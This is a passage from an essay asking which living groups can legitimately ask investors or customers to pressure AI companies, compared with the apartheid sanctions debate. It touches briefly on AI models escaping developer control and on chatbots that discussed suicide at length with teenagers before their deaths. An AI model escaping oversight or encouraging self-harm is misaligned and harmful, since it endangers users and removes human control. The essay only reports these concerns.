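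When Desmond Tutu argued for divestment over climate change in 2014, he did not claim a mandate from future people. He argued that climate change was already causing harm, that God had told the first humans to look after the garden of Eden, and that it made no sense to invest in companies that "undermine our future". By saying "our", he included himself among the people at risk. But while he had been a victim of apartheid in 1986, by 2014 he was an old man warning about harm that would mostly come after his death, in 2021.

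Tutu could speak about boycotts from experience, having lived in a country under one. He recalled that the pressure from abroad had been moral as well as economic. He wrote that campaigners could not necessarily bankrupt oil companies but could reduce their political influence. Living under apartheid gave him no special knowledge of the climate, however, and he relied on scientists for that.

Tutu's moral reputation is harder to assess. It gave readers a reason to listen and to believe that he was sincere, but it could not give them permission from the people he spoke for. Black workers who disagreed with him about sanctions could at least protest, and foreigners who cared to look could see that he did not speak for everyone. People who will be born in 2090 cannot protest now, even though a future Nigerian might think that Tutu asked for far too little, or that her grandparents needed the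 oil money more than she needed cooler summers.

The people who could have answered Tutu were those who would bear the losses, such as South Africa's coal miners. The argument about sanctions in the 1980s had centered on workers like them, and the country still got most of its electricity from coal in 2014. Tutu reassured his readers that fighting climate change need not mean trading in their cars for bicycles, but he did not mention the miners.

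## Living people and groups who might make an appeal about AI

Future generations cannot ask for a boycott, but many living people have complaints about AI companies. By December 2026, several campaigns were asking customers or investors to act on such complaints. Most of these campaigners spoke for themselves or for pensioners. Few could cite a request for economic pressure from people whom AI had harmed, and none of the most prominent campaigns could cite a request for economic pressure over a possible catastrophe.

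### Leaving ChatGPT

QuitGPT, the largest boycott, asks people to delete OpenAI's ChatGPT. Its organisers explained its origins in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps technology workers disclose wrongdoing. The campaign began when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave millions of dollars to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports President Trump. The organisers want OpenAI's executives to stop such donations, and the company to refuse to supply AI for the mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. They will end the boycott only once OpenAI has verifiably met these demands.

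These terms are clear, but they have little to do with losing control of AI, and the organisers say they are "not an anti-AI movement". VU Amsterdam's *The growing popularity of the Boycot ChatGPT campaign* (2026) describes the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman as one of the campaign's driving forces. The organisers follow his advice that a boycott should be narrow and easy. Resist and Unsubscribe, a February 2026 campaign against various large technology companies, recommends QuitGPT to supporters who want to take only one action.

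It is hard to tell how many people have joined. In June 2026 the campaign claimed four million participants. According to *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Tom's Guide, 2026), this figure drew on website signatures, social media shares and app-use data, so one person might be counted more than once. The organisers also estimate that they led over 200,000 people to cancel subscriptions and thereby cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. At $20 a month, those subscriptions would bring in $48 million a year, so the estimate assumes that each dollar of lost annual revenue lowers the company's value by about $31. OpenAI was not on a stock exchange, so nobody could check this against a share price. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had ruled out a listing in 2026, citing safety, according to *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026).

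Supporters give up very little by joining the boycott. When the organisers told friends about the donation, a typical reply was "I'll just switch." A boycott this easy to join hardly needs an appeal to justify it. But a customer who moves from ChatGPT to Anthropic's Claude takes money from one company racing to build more powerful AI and gives it to another, which does little for anyone who fears a catastrophe.

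The same organisers run a second campaign, against Leading the Future, a political fund that Brockman and other technology investors set up to influence elections. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* lists Sunrise, Indivisible and Mijente among more than 50 groups that want politicians to refuse the fund's money. The petition, Action Network's *No AI money in politics*, is worded more like an appeal. It uses "we" for employees whose bosses make them use AI, for students, and for rural communities where data centres go up "without our consent". However, it asks voters to pressure politicians and does not ask anybody to stop buying from AI companies or investing in them.

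### Asking Anthropic to wait

Anthropic held its initial public offering (IPO) on 19 November 2026. A month earlier, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, had asked it to wait. Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* reports that he wanted the company to resolve concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development before an offering that could value it at $2 trillion. Levine oversees pension funds worth $330 billion that serve more than 750,000 people, according to the Chinese financial news site Jinrongjie (金融界, 2026). He warned that a catastrophic accident after the offering could lower the share price.

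Levine answers to New York's voters, which gives him a stronger mandate over the city's pensions than most campaigners have on any issue. But he was not asking anyone to divest. The city had less than $10 million in Anthropic, held through private funds, according to another Chinese site, Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), citing CNBC. That is at most about $13 per member. Refusing to buy shares in an IPO can affect a company more than selling existing ones, because the money paid for newly issued shares goes to the company. But the refusal makes no difference if another buyer takes the same shares at the same price.

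The SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, wrote to Goldman Sachs, JP Morgan and Morgan Stanley on 21 October, asking them to postpone the sale they were arranging. In November it urged pension trustees to be cautious about buying. SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that AI may displace vast numbers of workers and pose existential risks, but it focuses mainly on investors' long-term returns. Scherer (2026), in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public*, also wrote on behalf of savers. He pointed to nearly $900 billion in spending commitments and feared that workers, small investors and retirees would be left to pay the bills.

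Pensioners could also lose money if their funds don't invest. Hornstein reports in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some of the biggest public pension plans were poised to gain from the offering. A fund that divested before such a gain would be giving up its members' money for safety, and a retired teacher could fairly ask whether she had agreed to that. She is in a much stronger position than a cannery worker near East London was in 1989, because she can complain to trustees who owe her legal duties.

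The day before the sale, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that the San Francisco nonprofit had joined other critics in signing *The MisAnthropic Statement*. About ninety people had signed it, most of them professors or heads of organisations. They accuse Anthropic of racing to be first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. They call on readers to "reject" the company's attempt to amass power but do not ask investors to refuse the shares, although one signatory, Bill McKibben, had helped to lead the campaign for divestment from fossil fuels.

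On the morning of Anthropic's IPO, protesters outside the Nasdaq exchange in New York held signs reading "Freeze AI". Organisers demanded a freeze on reckless AI development and no bailout for the industry, according to Hendrix (2026) in *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say*. James Inniss, of New York Communities for Change, called Anthropic a threat "not Terminator-Skynet-style, even though that might be true, but pension fund-style". He meant that a crash in AI shares could destroy people's retirement savings.

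Another speaker, Brandon Cuicchi, came from ACT UP New York. People with AIDS and their supporters founded ACT UP in 1987, and it soon became famous for demanding faster access to new drugs. That history would make it an important witness on whether sick people would accept slower AI. But Cuicchi talked about hospitals replacing staff with AI, and did not say whether patients would wait longer for a cure.

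Digital Journal's *'We don't want to die'* (2026) reports that around a hundred people protested outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. The words in its headline are a complaint the protesters make on their own behalf. They are entitled to make it, but in doing so they don't give an investor permission to impose losses on anyone else.

### A boycott with an appeal behind it

At least one boycott of a company that builds AI rests on an appeal from people who say the company has harmed them. In April 2025 the Palestinian committee that coordinates the boycott campaign launched in 2005 made Microsoft a priority target and asked people to stop buying its games and Xbox consoles, because Microsoft sold cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli military. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit, after journalists reported that the unit had stored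 recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on its servers.

The doubts about whom the 2005 signatories speak for apply to this appeal too. But it names a company, a product and a wrong, and the company could end the wrong without giving up AI. An investor could cite the appeal when asking Microsoft to end a military contract, but it gives no reason to object to Microsoft training a more powerful model for office work.

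Pension money may already support similar uses of AI. Business and Human Rights Centre's *Saving for the future or threatening the future* reports that at least 182 pension funds had invested in companies developing high-risk AI. The research covered 32 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose generative AI had current or possible military uses. Many of the teachers and nurses who save with such funds apparently do not know this. In Resilience's *Washington State invests my pension in genocide. I'm demanding divestment* (2026), one saver describes a campaign by American workers for divestment from companies that profit from weapons and surveillance. These savers can object to how a fund uses their money without an appeal from anyone. If they also claim to act for civilians in a war zone, they need to find out what those civilians want.

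### Writers, teachers and data workers

Trade unions do well on the tests of cost and correction, because their members stand to lose pay and can overrule their leaders by voting. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days against film and television companies, partly over AI. Its members gave up pay during the strike, and 99 per cent of those who voted then approved a contract in which the companies agreed not to treat AI output as a writer's work or force writers to use AI. The writers bargained over how employers could use the technology and did not ask for it to stop.

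That resembles what COSATU wanted from companies leaving South Africa, and it gives investors a specific demand to support, since they could press a studio to keep the contract. But about nine in ten American workers belong to no union, and those who do may want different things from AI. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers accepted $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic for an academy to train teachers to use AI. The union may have been right that its members needed the training, but anyone who quotes it on whether AI should slow down should mention this funding.

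Data workers, who label the examples that AI models learn from, are closer to the cannery workers than Hollywood writers are. In January 2023 *Time* reported that Sama, a contractor in Nairobi, had paid Kenyans between about $1.32 and $2 an hour to read and label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. The labels helped train a filter for ChatGPT. In May 2023 more than 150 people who had done such work for various technology companies voted in Nairobi to form a union. A year later 97 Kenyan workers wrote to President Biden that their conditions amounted to "modern day slavery", and asked him to hold American technology companies to fair labour standards abroad.

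These workers know the wrong firsthand, and some had already suffered from a company's departure. Sama ended its OpenAI contract early, in 2022, after a dispute about illegal images. *Time* found that most of the labellers moved to lower-paid work and some lost their jobs. One recalled telling the managers that the work was how they provided for their families. An investor who sold her shares in OpenAI's partners to protest against the labellers' wages, without asking for better ones, might help cause the loss of work they feared. The workers' letter asked for fair treatment by American companies, not for those companies to leave.

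### Bereaved parents and a neighbourhood in Memphis

Megan Garcia's son Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he killed himself in Florida in February 2024, after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. She sued the company that October. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had discussed it at length with ChatGPT, and other families later filed suits too.

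The parents' requests are specific. The Raines asked the court for damages, age checks, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and in November Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The parents got part of what they wanted without any divestment, though the companies were also under pressure from regulators and bad publicity.

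Each parent speaks with great authority about one child. A parent who settles a lawsuit, as Garcia did in January 2026, withdraws only her own claim. The parents also cannot speak for every user. When OpenAI replaced one of its older models in August 2025, some users complained that they had lost a companion they relied on, and the company brought the model back within days. An adult who finds comfort in a chatbot may have good reasons to oppose a rule that a bereaved parent proposes, though it is hard to see what such an adult would lose from age checks that worked.

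People living near the Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, object to its air pollution. Elon Musk's company xAI opened the site in 2024 near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood that freed slaves founded after the Civil War. The company powered it partly with gas turbines that had no air permits. By April 2025 environmental lawyers had counted 35 turbines, but xAI had applied for permits for only 15. Residents packed a public hearing to oppose the permits, and the civil rights organisation NAACP threatened to sue. In July the county approved permits for the 15 turbines.

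Some of the same activists had helped defeat an oil pipeline through the area in 2021, so they knew how to organise. No vote of residents established that the activists spoke for everyone. The mayor and the chamber of commerce supported the project for its tax revenue, part of which the city set aside for nearby communities. Still, people who breathe the exhaust have a better claim to say whether the money is worth it than officials who live elsewhere. SpaceX, which took over xAI, sold shares to the public in 2026, and its investors could reasonably cite the residents' objections when asking for cleaner power. Those objections do not amount to a demand to stop training models, since a site with no turbines would satisfy most of the complaint and might train a more dangerous model.

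### What their treatment shows about a catastrophe

None of these groups speaks for everyone a catastrophe would kill. The standing that comes from suffering one harm does not extend to other harms. Megan Garcia's loss gives her no special knowledge of whether a future model might escape its developers' control, and a Kenyan labeller has no more right than a Nigerian minister to decide how long sick people should wait for new drugs. A campaigner who puts a grieving mother on a platform to argue for a worldwide pause she has not asked for is using her authority for something it does not cover.

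A campaigner could reply that these cases show how AI companies treat people who cannot refuse. Boxtown's residents could not refuse the exhaust, and the labellers could refuse their work only by giving up a wage they needed. Nobody can refuse the risk of an AI catastrophe either. The campaigner would argue that a company that disregards neighbours who can object at a hearing is unlikely to take more care over strangers who have no hearing to attend.

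This argument properly uses the victims' testimony as evidence of the companies' character. Suppose an investor thinks a company is as likely as not to cut corners on catastrophic risk, and that a company that does so is twice as likely to run turbines without a permit as one that does not. When she hears that the company ran turbines without a permit, she should raise her estimate that it cuts corners on catastrophic risk from one half to two-thirds. That is a good reason to trust the company's assurances less and to demand outside inspection.

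The comparison has a weakness, because executives do not live next to the turbines but would die in a catastrophe too. Self-interest gives them a reason to prevent a catastrophe that they lack for protecting the turbines' neighbours. That reason may not be enough, since they might accept a small chance of dying for a large chance of wealth or fame. A company might also treat its neighbours and contractors well and still lose control of a model. Evidence about how a company treats these people helps an investor judge whether to believe it, but does not show that anyone has consented to a slowdown, so the investor still needs another way to justify the losses a slowdown would cause.

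### Polls and signatures against superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, addresses catastrophic risk by asking for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people at most tasks. The signatories would lift the ban only once scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and under control, and once it had "strong public buy-in" (Fortune, 2025). More than 100,000 people signed within weeks.

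The first signatories listed in the institute's announcement (Hardin, 2026) include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. People who disagree about almost everything else are less likely to have copied one another's opinion, so their agreement counts for more than agreement among a hundred members of one organisation. But each signatory speaks only for themselves, and a celebrity may lose little if AI slows down.

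The statement is clear about what its supporters want but less clear about who would decide when to lift the ban. The ban would also apply to everyone, so a signatory could consistently support it and still oppose a campaign against one company, if she feared that a less careful rival would overtake that company. COSATU's delegates reasoned similarly when they backed comprehensive sanctions but criticised selective ones. An investor who sells her shares in a single developer therefore cannot assume that the signatories support her.

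A poll that the institute ran at the same time gives a better idea of wider opinion. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*, reports that the public generally agreed with the statement. Of the 2,000 American adults polled, 64 per cent thought either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent wanted fast development without regulation. The 64 per cent includes both people who want to wait and people who want to stop for good, and the two groups would disagree once scientists declared the technology safe. Orkin's figure of 67 per cent support for sanctions in South Africa also combined conditional and unconditional supporters.

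Support for sanctions there fell to 40 per cent when the question mentioned Black job losses, so a question that states a drawback is more informative. Gallup asked such a question about AI in the spring of 2025, in a survey of more than 3,000 American adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. Eighty per cent said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". Nine per cent said it should develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer such rules.

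The majority is large, and the question was reasonably balanced because each option had a drawback. But few people can picture the drawback of "developing AI capabilities more slowly." It is milder than the job losses in Orkin's question, and respondents didn't have to imagine losing anything of their own. The rules also covered data security, which someone might want for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. A harder question would be, "Would you support a five-year pause in developing the most powerful AI if it meant that a treatment for your own or a close relative's illness would arrive five years later?" An interviewer should then repeat the question with the likely reduction in catastrophic risk included, because Orkin's question included a loss but no benefit.

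A person can sensibly keep using ChatGPT while she votes for limits that would apply to everybody, because giving it up alone would close no data centre and would lose her a useful tool. Some people think that using AI already shows what a person wants. TechSpot's *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?* reports that in October 2026 Cyrus Beschloss, who runs a company called Verb, complained that self-described opponents of data centres, or of AI in general, use AI. This inference is no better than the one Buthelezi drew from the queues outside foreign-owned factories in South Africa.

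All these respondents were Americans, who make up about 4 per cent of the world's population. An American pension fund can use their answers as a guide to its own members' views, but the answers are not evidence that Nigerians or Pakistanis accept a slowdown.

### Laboratory staff

People who work at AI companies know things about the danger that outsiders cannot. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, eleven of them from OpenAI, published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using contracts that forbid criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards and regulators, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign such a contract when he left OpenAI, though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth.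 OpenAI later said it would not take the shares away.

Kokotajlo's refusal is good evidence of sincerity, as was Tutu's willingness to risk a treason charge. The letter is also a reason to be careful when interpreting other employees' silence. An engineer who might lose her shares is under far less pressure than South African shop stewards were when they could be imprisoned for praising sanctions, but that pressure may still be enough to keep her quiet.

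In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They said the world lacks the tools to slow the most advanced AI deliberately, and asked the American government to support an international effort to build those tools. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause".

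The signatories are knowledgeable, but they also create the risk, and Amodei signed alongside his staff. Slowing every company at once might do a market leader little harm and would hold back its rivals, so he could gain or lose from a slowdown. The statement is strong evidence that insiders take the danger seriously, but it is almost useless as an appeal to investors because the signatories asked for something only governments can do.

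OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026, accusing them of breaking its rules on sensitive information, the Associated Press reported. They dispute this. Korbak said that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI denies that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. If the researchers are right, outsiders should worry about what other employees are not telling them. But the three complained about their dismissal and its effect on open disagreement inside the company, and an investor who sold her shares on their behalf would be guessing at what they wanted.

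If many AI laboratory staff asked investors to withhold money, their appeal would be the best available evidence that the danger was serious. They would still have no authority to speak for a patient waiting for a treatment, and nobody outside the companies could vote them out.

### Religious leaders and citizens' assemblies

Some religious leaders have spoken about AI much as Tutu spoke about the climate. Pope Francis asked governments at the start of 2024 for a binding international treaty on AI, and later that year he told G7 leaders that no machine should ever choose to kill a person. His successor, Leo XIV, said in May 2025 that he chose his name partly because of AI, since an earlier Pope Leo had defended workers during the industrial revolution. Hardin also counts faith leaders among the first signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence.

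A pope can reach over a billion Catholics in countries where few people have heard of the Future of Life Institute, and he may notice harms to poor people that investors overlook. But he has less direct experience than Tutu had in 1986. Cardinals choose him, and ordinary Catholics cannot correct him on AI policy. Investors can weigh his reasons, but his office does not make those reasons evidence of his church's consent.

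It is also fair to ask whom campaign groups answer to. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. More recently, groups such as ControlAI have sponsored popular videos, including an episode of the science programme *SciShow* with 1.8 million views. As with the foreign money that Buthelezi complained about, the source of the funds is not evidence for or against the warning, but it is a reason not to assume that a well-funded campaign has wide public support.

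A citizens' assembly avoids some of these problems by choosing its members at random. Members hear experts from different sides, discuss the question for several days and then vote. In early 2024 the Belgian government convened 60 randomly selected people to advise on the European Union's AI policy. In 2021 the organisers of a Global Assembly on the climate chose 100 people from around the world by lottery. Critics can't accuse such members of volunteering because they already had strong opinions, although some of those invited will decline.

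An assembly about AI catastrophe would consist of people exposed to the danger, some of whom would also lose from a slowdown. Its members could say how much delay in medicine they would accept for how much safety, a question pollsters have avoided. But if one person in a hundred has a fatal illness that faster AI might cure, the chance that a random group of 100 includes none of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. To be sure of hearing from such patients, organisers would have to invite them as witnesses or reserve places for them.

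Random selection also gives an assembly's members no authority over anyone else. Ireland dealt with this by holding a national vote after its assembly. In 2017 a clear majority of the assembly's 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, and in a referendum the next year 66 per cent of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. The world has no way to hold such a referendum on AI. An assembly also dissolves when it has finished, so if a slowdown hurt people more than its members had expected, somebody would have to convene another one to withdraw the request.

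### The candidates compared

The table applies all five tests to each group.

| | Exposure | Cost | Correction | Specificity | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poll majorities | To catastrophe, like everyone | Slower AI, with no personal loss named | None needed, since each speaks only for himself or herself | Low | Only if someone polls them again |
| Signatories of the 2025 statement | To catastrophe, like everyone | Varies, small for celebrities | None for non-signatories | A ban with two conditions | Individuals can; nobody can for the whole group |
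| Trade unions | To changes in members' jobs | Members' pay | By members' votes | High, in contracts | By a new vote or contract |
| Kenyan data workers | To low pay and disturbing material | Their own jobs if companies leave | Within their union, not for all workers | Fair labour standards | Possible, if foreigners listen |
| Bereaved families | To the death of a child | Little further loss from the changes they seek | Each family speaks for itself | High | Each can settle its own case |
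| Memphis residents | To pollution | Possible loss of local tax revenue | At public meetings, without a vote | High, on turbines and permits | Possible, through local groups |
| Laboratory staff | To catastrophe, with inside knowledge | Jobs and shares, for some | None by the public | High in 2024, lower in 2026 | Possible, though contracts may silence them |
| Religious leaders | To catastrophe, like everyone | Little | Very little | Varies | Free to change their minds |
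| Citizens' assemblies | To catastrophe, like everyone | As varied as the public's | None, unless a public vote follows | Could be high | Only by convening another |

The groups best able to correct their spokesmen are those exposed to a particular harm, because sharing an employer or breathing the same air leads people to organise. Catastrophic risk threatens everyone, but the world's population has no shared workplace, meeting place or vote through which to respond. An investor can ask Kenyan labellers through their union what they want from OpenAI, but there is no similar body she can ask what 8 billion people would give up to be safer.
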